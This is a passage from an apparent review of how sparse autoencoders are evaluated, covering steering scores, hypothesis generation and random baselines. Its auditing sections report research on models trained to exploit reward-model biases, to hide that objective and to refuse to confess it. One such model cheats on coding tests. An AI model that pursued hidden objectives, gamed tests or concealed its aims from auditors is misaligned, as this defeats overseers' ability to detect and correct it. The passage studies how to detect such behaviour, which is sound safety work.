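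They measured this difference with two scores. Both start from a list of the 20 tokens that the logit lens associates most strongly with the latent's direction. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are on the list. For the output score, they strengthen the latent while the model continues a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". They then find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has V tokens, they compute

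$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p$$

and subtract the value of P without steering. With Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, the factor in brackets is almost 1 for any highly ranked token. The output score is therefore close to the probability that the strongest listed token comes next. It was 0.81 for the "hair" latent and 0.000005 for the "primary" latent.

High input scores occurred mainly in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third. Few latents had both, and those that did often promoted words that follow the listed word. For example, a latent for "contact" produced "lenses".

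The researchers then discarded latents with low output scores. Without a filter, the steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens each. With a threshold of 0.9, they contained 1.1 to 1.4, and discarding the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. This result is partly circular, because the same list of tokens defines both the filter and success. AxBench is a better check, since its judge looks for the concept in the description:

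| Method, Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, no filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement by comparing their best results with those of Wu and colleagues. Against their own unfiltered run, the improvement from filtering was smaller, a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The comparison with ReFT-r1 is also uneven, because ReFT-r1's score covers all the concepts, including those whose latents the filter removes. In the earlier experiment, a threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60% of latents.

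### Interpretability as a guide to steering

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAE latents that people can understand easily are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs, six levels of sparsity and three language models. They measured each SAE's interpretability with SAEBench's automated metric, which tests the latents' descriptions. To measure steering, they applied AxBench's procedure to 100 of each SAE's latents.

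They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs of SAEs that both scores rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Over all 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.298, so the scores agreed on about 65% of pairs. The relationship was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, and was not clear at an L0 of 320 or more.

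Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much each one changes the model's confidence in its next token. If p is the probability of the most likely next token, their measure is

$$\Delta C = -\ln p_{\text{steered}} + \ln p_{\text{unsteered}}$$

If strengthening a latent raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.6, ΔC is about −1.1, and if it lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.2, ΔC is about +1.1. They looked for large changes in either direction. These were the average steering scores:

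| Selection of latents | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence (ΔC) | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The new rule beat the output score by 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% on average. The paper's headline figure of 52.52% is instead the average difference between the two rules' percentage improvements over no selection, which were 146% and 75% for Gemma-2-2B. The scores for ΔC may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers tested several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

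After this selection, τ between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Someone who wants an SAE for steering therefore gains little from picking the most interpretable one, at least by this metric. ΔC finds latents that strongly affect the next token, regardless of what they represent. The judge then checks whether this effect matches the description.

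All these rules are meant to find a single good latent, but there may not be one if an SAE has split the concept across several. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Latents with directions very similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that a selection rule should include these neighbours too.

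### A reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer what they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They replaced Neuronpedia's descriptions with labels that people had written. These were the tags on posts in 11 forums of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, such as "baseball" on a post in the sports forum. Their procedure has five steps:

1. For each latent and each post, compute the share of tokens on which the latent is active, and predict that a tag applies if this share exceeds a threshold.
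2. Score every pair of a latent and a tag by a version of F1 that penalises false positives heavily.
3. Discard tags with few posts, and latents with output scores below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs in each forum.
5. Clamp each latent at 20 different strengths, and choose the best strength for each pair on instructions other than those used for scoring.

Step 2 computes F1 as if every tag applied to one post in 1,000, so for a tag that applies to 1% of posts, each false positive counts about ten times. This favours latents that rarely fire on posts about other topics, even if they miss some posts about the tagged one.

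Jørgensen and Hansen tested the chat version of Gemma-2-9B at two layers. In several cases, steering scored close to LoRA's AxBench results for this model, which were 0.602 and 0.580. Prompting scored higher overall. They note that prompting is a hard baseline to match because the model was trained to follow instructions, whereas they describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model. In one example, a model steered with a latent for alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French, then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave this response a score of 1.5.

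The latents and LoRA were compared on different concepts. Wu and colleagues fixed 500 concepts, then tested how well each method produced them. Jørgensen and Hansen searched for pairs in which a latent already matched a tag, and kept the best. They took LoRA's scores from AxBench rather than training it on those tags. The tags were probably easier targets, too. Prompting also scored higher on them than on Neuronpedia's descriptions, so LoRA might have as well.

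Suppose a dictionary scores 1.0 when steering towards 50 concepts and 0 when steering towards another 450. Its average score is 0.1 over all 500 concepts and 1.0 over the best 50. Both averages are correct, but the first is relevant to someone who already has a concept in mind, and the second to someone who is content with whatever concepts the dictionary handles well.

The reply provides better evidence on why the SAEs in AxBench did badly. On the concept rating alone, prompting scored far higher than SAEs with Neuronpedia's descriptions, but most of that gap disappeared with the new tags, even though both methods were aiming at the same tags. This supports the view that many of the original descriptions were wrong or hard to use. The choice of latents also mattered, since the ones the procedure selected steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia descriptions.

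Other possible explanations have less support. The filter on output scores in step 3 helped only modestly, and sparser SAEs were not much better than denser ones. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues chose it separately for every concept, so tuning the strength for each pair is not a real difference between the studies. Jørgensen and Hansen did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well, so the method may also depend on the model or its SAEs.

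### What a steering score measures

A steering score depends on the latent's direction, its label, the rule that selected it, the steering strength and the judge. The judge and the scoring rules can affect the score more than the method being tested. At layer 31, the score without filtering was 0.140 in AxBench but 0.387 when Arad and colleagues repeated the experiment. Their filter changed the score by much less than this. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the difference between the two experiments.

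Arad and colleagues also averaged the ratings in a different order from Wu and colleagues. Suppose one response is rated 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another is rated 0, 2 and 2. Wu and colleagues would score each response first, giving both a 0, for an average of 0. Arad and colleagues would first average the ratings to 1, 1 and 2, giving a score of 1.2. Averaging first never lowers a score and often raises it, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

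Judges also make individual mistakes. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, steering with a latent for ornithology turned a history of Walt Disney into the life story of a small bird, but the judge gave the output 0 for the concept.

Scores also depend on how the latent is applied. Wu and colleagues got an average score of 0.165 from SAEs when they added the latent's direction and 0.088 when they clamped the latent. Steering more strongly made the responses less relevant to the instructions with every method. All the scores come from a search over strengths, so they show how well a direction can work at a well-chosen strength, and a user who has no way to choose the strength should expect worse results.

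Wang and colleagues roughly doubled the steering scores by selecting latents, without changing any dictionary. An average over selected latents therefore shows that a dictionary contains some useful directions, while an average over all latents also depends on how many of them affect the output at all.

The comparison of SAEs with ReFT-r1 in AxBench comes closest to isolating the effect of the direction, because both are tested with the same concepts, judge and search for a steering strength. ReFT-r1 also steers along one direction per concept but scores more than three times as high, so a single direction can evidently steer much better than the SAE's latents did. The dictionary may still contain good directions, because a wrong description could have led to the wrong latent being chosen, and the labelled examples were used only to find latents that detect a concept well. A more direct test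 would use one set of instructions to find the latent in the dictionary that steers best towards each fixed concept, and another set to score it.

Even if such a search succeeded, it might not identify the network's own unit for the concept. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAE directions were nearly perpendicular to those of the logit lens, even when both methods steered successfully. Very different directions can therefore lead a model to write about the same topic.

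A low steering score is also only weak evidence against a latent. The network has to detect the word "primary" in its input, for example, and a correct decomposition might well contain a latent that does this but has little effect on which words come next.

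## Finding concepts that nobody listed beforehand

All the tests so far start from a named concept, such as French text, gender or baseball. But people also study networks to find things they did not think to look for, such as a flaw in a chatbot that its developers do not suspect, and then they have no concept to label, remove or steer towards.

### The argument from unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that tests of named concepts leave out what SAEs do best. Their argument has four steps:

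1. Linear probes, prompts and similar baselines need someone to specify the concept, often with labelled examples.
2. Nobody has to specify a concept to train an SAE, so its latents may include concepts that nobody thought of.
3. A test that names the concept at the start therefore gives the baselines the very thing that a search for unknown concepts has to find.
4. An SAE can lose every such test and still be the better tool for the search.

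Detection, steering and unlearning start with a concept the researcher has already chosen, whereas the goal of discovery is to find one. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher can't pick it out in advance as the answer to their question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may understand surprise without knowing that headlines expressing it get more clicks.

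They also give an example from a language model that wrote a couplet whose lines end in "grab it" and "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active as soon as the first line ended. This suggested that the model represents the rhyme before it writes the second line, and intervention experiments confirmed this. Few people would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that position.

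The argument shows that the earlier tests are incomplete, but not that SAEs are good at discovery. Topic models, which group texts by subject, can also propose concepts that nobody listed, and so can a language model that reads the texts. An SAE has to beat these baselines at discovery, and the wins of linear probes and prompts in the earlier tests are little evidence of whether it can.

### Generating hypotheses from text

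Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, present a method called HypotheSAEs. It takes texts that each come with an outcome, such as headlines with their clicks or speeches with the speaker's party, and looks for concepts that predict the outcome:

1. Turn each text into an embedding and train a small SAE on the embeddings.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. Adjust the penalty until the desired number of latents remains.
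3. Show a language model some texts on which a remaining latent is strongly active and some on which it is weakly active, and ask what distinguishes them. Do this three times and keep the description that best predicts the latent's activity.

Each description is a hypothesis, but it may predict the outcome less well than the latent does. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on this loss. Let Z be 1 when the latent is active and 0 otherwise, let Ẑ be 1 when a text fits the description, and let the outcome Y lie between 0 and 1. The separation score of the latent is

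$$S(Z) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]\,\right|$$

and the score of the description satisfies

$$S(\hat Z) \;\ge\; S(Z) - \frac{1-\min(P, R)}{\min(\Pr[Z=0],\, \Pr[\hat Z=0])}$$

Here P is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the latent, and R is the share of texts activating the latent that fit the description. Suppose the average outcome is 0.7 when a latent is active and 0.4 otherwise, so S(Z) is 0.3. If P and R are both 0.9, and the latent and the description each apply to 5% of texts, the loss is at most 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11. The description's score is then at least 0.19. If P falls to 0.6, the loss could be as large as 0.42, so the formula no longer guarantees a positive score.

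Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic clusters the embeddings, and a language model then names the clusters. NLParam trains a neural network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to describe its units. HypoGeniC prompts a language model with labelled examples to generate hypotheses directly.

In one test with known answers, the researchers marked Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of five topics, and each method had to recover the topics from these marks alone. The other tests used headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset, and a language model checked which held-out texts fitted each one. A hypothesis counted as significant if it still helped to predict the outcome in a regression that included all 20.

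| Method | Recovery of hidden topics (F1) | Significant hypotheses (of 60) | Headlines (AUC) | Speeches (AUC) | Cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 45 | 0.69 | 0.70 | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 23 | 0.62 | 0.64 | $0.19 |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 24 | 0.66 | 0.65 | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.68 | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs found about twice as many significant hypotheses as any other method, but together they predicted the outcomes only slightly better than the best competitor's. Its main advantage was the variety of its hypotheses. On restaurant reviews, HypoGeniC predicted the ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, partly with hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restate the rating. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

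A statistically significant hypothesis can still be uninteresting. HypotheSAEs also found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" is more common in Republican speeches, probably because Republicans held the majority at the time and handled more of the procedure. The headlines provide better evidence of real discovery. An earlier study had already used a language model to propose five hypotheses about them, which predicted engagement with an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant.

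As in the earlier tests, the results depend partly on the selection procedure. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) notes that the second step works with any statistical model, so researchers can control for other variables when they choose latents. If they controlled for whether a speech came from the House or the Senate, for example, the same dictionary might yield fewer hypotheses about Senate procedure.

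The SAE in this method decomposes embeddings from a network that is not itself being studied. The method's success shows that the SAE's latents are useful for describing texts, but it is weaker evidence that the latents are the units of any network.

### Asking a language model instead

Language models may now be good enough to read the texts and report what they notice. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with Goodfire's public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. They ran texts through Llama and recorded which of the SAE's roughly 65,000 latents were active in each. To compare two collections, they looked for latents active in many more texts of one than of the other. A language model turned the top latents into at most ten hypotheses, and another checked each hypothesis against every text.

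A comparison of xAI's Grok-4 with nine other models on the same 1,000 prompts, for example, showed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often. In the baselines, a language model listed the differences between pairs of responses and then summarised or clustered the lists. The SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average than the baselines' did, and the baselines cost two to eight times as much.

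The SAE had a clearer advantage at finding correlations. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian text with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They recovered the correlations by looking for pairs of latents that often occurred together but had unrelated descriptions. A language model given all 1,000 texts found the correlations only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts. With latents, a computer can count how often each pair of concepts occurs together, so the search doesn't depend on a language model detecting a coincidence in a few texts out of a thousand.

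The result for comparing collections is less certain. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) improved the language-model baseline and found that it described how two models' behaviour differs about as well as an SAE-based method. The baseline also typically found more abstract differences. Jiang and colleagues had already noticed that their SAE tended to find specific habits, such as asking clarifying questions, while the language models named broader qualities, such as flawed reasoning. An SAE isn't necessary for finding such differences, but it may still be the better choice for someone who wants specific ones or has many collections to compare on a limited budget.

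### An auditing game with four teams

Finding a flaw that nobody suspected is closest to what developers would want from a dictionary. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game. One team trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it had learned that reward models prefer. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training. The team first trained Claude on synthetic documents about 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. It then trained Claude to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal this objective. Claude also exploited the other five.

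Four other teams, who knew none of this, examined the model for anything concerning. Three of them had its weights and a sample of its training data. The decisive step was finding the synthetic documents about the biases, which made up one in 10,000 texts in that data.

| Team | Access | What led to the documents | Elapsed working hours | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | A latent for reward-model biases | 1.5 | 1.5 |
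| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Odd behaviours, then a latent for the biases | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Revealing answers and data searches | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Chat access only | Did not find them | Over 14 | Over 70 |

The fastest team, which took 1.5 hours, and the slowest of the three that succeeded, which took 11, both used SAEs. The organisers had planned a single SAE team, but split it after one researcher in New York found the documents before most of the California-based members were awake. The difference in time therefore reflects the investigators and their luck rather than their access to SAEs. Even the fast researcher had some bad luck, looking through almost 200 latents active on the full stop of the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" before finding the right one. They would have found it much sooner among the latents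 active on the word "behaviors".

Marks and colleagues later found that this success didn't require an SAE. They used the same sentence as the query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's, and a synthetic document came 20th. The search used a small separate model and none of the chatbot's internals, so the latent might only have been detecting text about AI behaviour.

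They reply that latents also work on inputs where the search fails. In one transcript, a user asks what wedding rings are made of, and the chatbot needlessly adds gold's atomic number, which is one of the preferences in the documents. Nothing in the text mentions reward models. When the researchers added up each latent's strength over the transcript, a latent for reward-model biases ranked 18th out of a million. The same latent was active on 96% of the markers that open the chatbot's turn in ordinary conversations. This is good evidence that the SAE can reveal a connection the network has learned but the text does not show. But the researchers already knew the answer when they ran these tests, so it is unclear whether an investigator who didn't know it would have found it.

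### Repeating the audit with software agents

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the secret. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a copy of the chatbot on which others can test their tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human teams with a software agent that can start afresh every time.

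The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with a model, may use one extra tool, and submits ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another language model judges whether any guess is right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

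| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Fixing the start of the answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Reports from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the audited model's outputs. A helper model writes many varied prompts, and the audited model continues plain text, writes what a user might say, or completes an answer whose first words the helper chose. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model.

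The SAE tool listed the latents active on 50 fixed prompts, after filtering out those that seemed like noise. It used the same Goodfire SAE that had worked well for Jiang and colleagues. Goodfire had trained this SAE on the ordinary Llama model, so it may have had no latents for behaviours that researchers instilled later. In the auditing game, by contrast, the SAEs' training data included the synthetic documents. The poor result therefore applies to one dictionary and one way of using it. It also illustrates that a dictionary's adequacy depends on the task, since the same dictionary was useful for describing texts but nearly useless to this agent.

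SAEs did help in one case, a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without an extra tool and in 8 with the SAE, whose latents pointed it towards AI governance. But two of the output-reading tools each led to success in 15 runs. In another case, the model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The SAE listed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not identify the cheating. A better investigator might have succeeded with the same evidence.

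Results also depend on how researchers make the flawed models. On models made with documents and the milder training against confession, tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, these tools lowered it by 3 to 4 points. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found a similar difference on these models with a newer tool that translates activations into text. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also reports that a test model's interpretability depends strongly on its training method.

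The training subject may also be unusually easy to identify in models made for such tests. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), training on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on the first few tokens of random text. Researchers can identify the subject without a dictionary by comparing activations before and after training.

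### False finds and missed concepts

Anyone who searches thousands of latents will find some patterns by chance. If none of 65,000 latents had a real connection to an outcome, about 3,250 would still pass a test at the 5% level. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore generates many hypotheses and applies formal statistical tests to them.

Peng and colleagues reply that people can check a discovery without the SAE. Once someone has the idea that surprise attracts clicks, they can label headlines for surprise directly. A latent that misses some surprising headlines does less harm when used for discovery than it would in a monitor, because it only has to suggest the idea. Claims about how a network works need a different check, such as changing the latent and observing the output. In the auditing game, strengthening the latents relevant to some biases made the biased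 answer less likely, and Marks and colleagues could not explain why.

Checking the flaws that a dictionary suggests can expose false finds, but it can't reveal a flaw for which the dictionary has no latent. Only tests with planted answers can measure how much a dictionary misses.

### Ranking dictionaries by what people find with them

Software agents can repeat an investigation enough times to compare tools. Each tool in AuditBench has 56 × 16 = 896 runs. If the runs are independent, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4.5 percentage points between two tools on these models. Two dictionaries could be compared in the same way. But the models have only 14 different behaviours, so a ranking might not hold for other flaws or other investigators. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the tools.

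All these studies mainly compare methods rather than dictionaries. They show that SAEs are sometimes useful for discovery, and for some purposes better or cheaper than the alternatives, but they don't show which SAE is best. To rank SAEs, researchers would have to change the dictionary and keep everything else the same, including the investigator, the selection rule and the way of describing latents. The hidden Wikipedia topics would suit such a test, because the answers are known and the whole procedure runs automatically.

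Researchers can also remove much of the investigator's influence. Besides running the full agent, Sheshadri and colleagues gave a language model a description of the hidden behaviour and had it judge whether each of a tool's outputs was strong evidence for that behaviour. Researchers could instead use the rank of the relevant latent on a fixed prompt, as in the wedding-ring example. After their game, Marks and colleagues compared dictionaries once and found that SAEs learned better latents for the biases when trained without the chat transcripts that otherwise made up a small share of their data. The result surprised them, and because they had only one hidden objective, they could not tell whether leaving out the transcripts would help to expose a different flaw.

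## Whether a high score shows that the right units were found

Inferring from a high task score that a dictionary contains the right units works only if dictionaries with the wrong units usually score lower. In terms of probability,

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{high score})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{high score})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{high score}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{high score}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

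Suppose a dictionary has a 50% chance of being right before it is tested, and 90% of right dictionaries get a high score. If 30% of wrong dictionaries also get a high score, then a high score raises the dictionary's probability of being right from 50% to 75%. If 85% of wrong dictionaries do, the probability rises only to 51%.

To test whether a high score shows that the right units were found, researchers can make dictionaries that are wrong on purpose and see whether the scores fall. They can also use artificial data whose true units they know, and see whether dictionaries that match those units more closely score higher.

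### Early tests with part of an answer key

In 2024, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues trained SAEs on networks that had learned chess or Othello from records of games. These networks have to track the board, so a good dictionary should have latents for facts such as "there is a knight on f3", and the researchers could check them for any position. The same year, Makelov, Lange and Nanda used a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the network does this, so Makelov and colleagues could use labels to build a dictionary for the task and compare SAEs with it.

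Neither approach extends easily to language models in general. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, the board-game scores do not apply to language models, and someone has to understand a task in detail before building a labelled dictionary for it. Both approaches also rely on human lists of what the network ought to represent, so a dictionary with the network's own units could score badly if the network stores the board in a form that the list leaves out.

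### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues made dictionaries wrong on purpose by fixing part of an SAE at random values and training the rest. They did this in three ways:

- With a frozen decoder, every latent keeps a random direction. Training adjusts only the encoder, which determines when each latent is active and how strongly.
- With a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a random mixture of the activation's entries. Training adjusts only its threshold and its direction.
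- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where activations have 2,304 dimensions. Their headline figures are close. The baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, the test of changing one attribute. But these figures come from different baselines. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK, a design that keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of tokens, at an L0 of 160:

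| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The 0.69 on probing comes from the frozen decoder, whose directions are not completely random because the researchers drew them to vary in the same way as real activations. The 0.73 on RAVEL and the close match on interpretability come from the soft-frozen decoder.

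On RAVEL, the frozen decoder's score of 0.55 is also barely above the roughly 0.5 from changing nothing. In single runs with an L0 of 160 or more, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74, so fixed random directions gave at most about half of the trained SAEs' improvement over changing nothing. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the baselines' similar scores there mean little. On probing, 0.69 and 0.72 are both small gains over the 0.65 from a single raw entry of the activation.

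The claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs also leaves out some consistent differences. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each test, across designs, baselines, layers and models. The trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 comparisons on probing and 20 on RAVEL. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the remaining cases are weak evidence that the baselines and trained SAEs perform equally well.

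### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen decoder is the most successful baseline on RAVEL, but it is also the least random. If r is a latent's starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to r, the latent can move as far as

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

and training chooses u. In 2,304 dimensions, a feature's direction is usually almost perpendicular to r, so the latent can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. Two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent coming within 0.8 of its start and also pointing exactly along a given feature is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out an exact match, but not a substantial partial one.

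They also tried stricter limits, including 0.95, which allows a latent a similarity of at most about 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction. The RAVEL score still fell only to 0.68. One possible explanation is that many latents jointly represent a feature. Suppose 25 equally active latents each have a similarity of 0.31 with a feature, and the rest of each direction is random. The random parts largely cancel when the directions are added, so the sum has a similarity of about 0.85 with the feature. RAVEL's mask can select thousands of latents, so it could use such groups.

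To test whether latents might be meaningful only in groups, Korznikov and colleagues probed with five latents and found that the best baseline trailed the trained SAE by 3% to 8%. But five latents is a small group by RAVEL's standards, and in the table above the soft-frozen decoder trails by much more than 8%. The decoder's RAVEL score is strong evidence that a dictionary can pass this test even if no single latent points along a true unit, but weaker evidence that the dictionary as a whole has learned nothing about the network.

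### Tests that ignore the directions

Probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. Chanin demonstrated this with a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B by shuffling the directions among its latents, so that a latent for French might get the direction of one for punctuation. Another version had random weights in both the encoder and the decoder, with thresholds set to give the same L0. These are the scores on a reduced version of the tests, with ten latents removed in SCR and TPP, the two tests of removing a concept:

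| SAE | Probing, k = 5 | Interpretability | SCR | TPP | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.046 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled directions | 0.857 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.004 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.291 |

Shuffling made no difference to probing or interpretability, so an SAE with a frozen decoder would be expected to do well on them, since its encoder is fully trained. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for these two tests, and it did worse. On probing it was no better than a single raw entry of the activation, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. High scores on these tests are some evidence that the encoder has learned something, but no evidence that the directions are right, and people rely on the directions to remove, change or steer a concept.

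SCR, TPP and RAVEL do depend on the directions, and all three scores collapsed when the directions were shuffled. RAVEL fell well below 0.5, the score for doing nothing, probably because SAEBench passes the activation through the SAE in the RAVEL test, and shuffled directions ruin the reconstruction. A low RAVEL score can thus result from poor reconstruction alone.

The last row helps explain how Chanin's results fit with those of Korznikov and colleagues. An SAE that has learned nothing does worse on every test, but when only one part is random, the other parts can learn to compensate, and the scores fall much less. Even the fully random SAE classified texts with an accuracy of 0.744, and Chanin warns that a casual reader could mistake it for a weak but meaningful dictionary.

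### Artificial data with known units

Artificial data allow a more direct check, because researchers can compare the latents with the units they built in. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so that its size and sparsity matched the data.

When all the units were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, but only 3 of the 3,200 units had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Two other designs did about as badly. A TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each activation, recovered 99.9% of the units. In a second version, a few units were common and most were rare, as seems to be true in language models. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the units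 and the others only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

TopK succeeded on the first set of activations, so they contained enough information to identify the units, and the other designs' failure there was not inevitable. But the test is hard because it has 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The average cosine similarity between a unit and its nearest neighbour is roughly 0.35, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench.

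Frozen versions of TopK also scored close to the fully trained version on Gemma-2-2B. By Korznikov and colleagues' own argument, close scores on Gemma cannot show whether the trained SAE recovered the network's units. The scores therefore do not justify their conclusion that TopK's success was an artefact of the artificial data.

SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, uses more realistic data. Its 16,384 units vary in frequency, and some tend to occur together. About two thirds of them belong to hierarchies, in which a unit such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" are never active together. Researchers train SAEs with only 4,096 latents on it, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test. An SAE design that fails even when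 activations are sums of a few directions is unlikely to work on a language model, but one that succeeds may still fail there.

Their results give some support to task scores, which were a better guide to the known units than reconstruction was for two SAE designs. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations poorly but matched the known units best, and on language models they also combine mediocre reconstruction with good task scores. Matching Pursuit SAEs repeatedly pick the latent whose direction best fits what remains of the activation and subtract its contribution. They reconstructed the activations well by exploiting small accidental overlaps between units, without learning the units themselves, and on language models they score poorly on SAEBench.

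However, Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last, behind BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which it had beaten in the original comparison. At an L0 of 100, the average similarity between units and latents was 0.38 for Matryoshka and 0.83 for TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not included. The two teams trained their SAEs differently and measured the match differently, so it is still unclear which design is best, even on a benchmark where all the true units are known.

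### Whether scores rise with known quality

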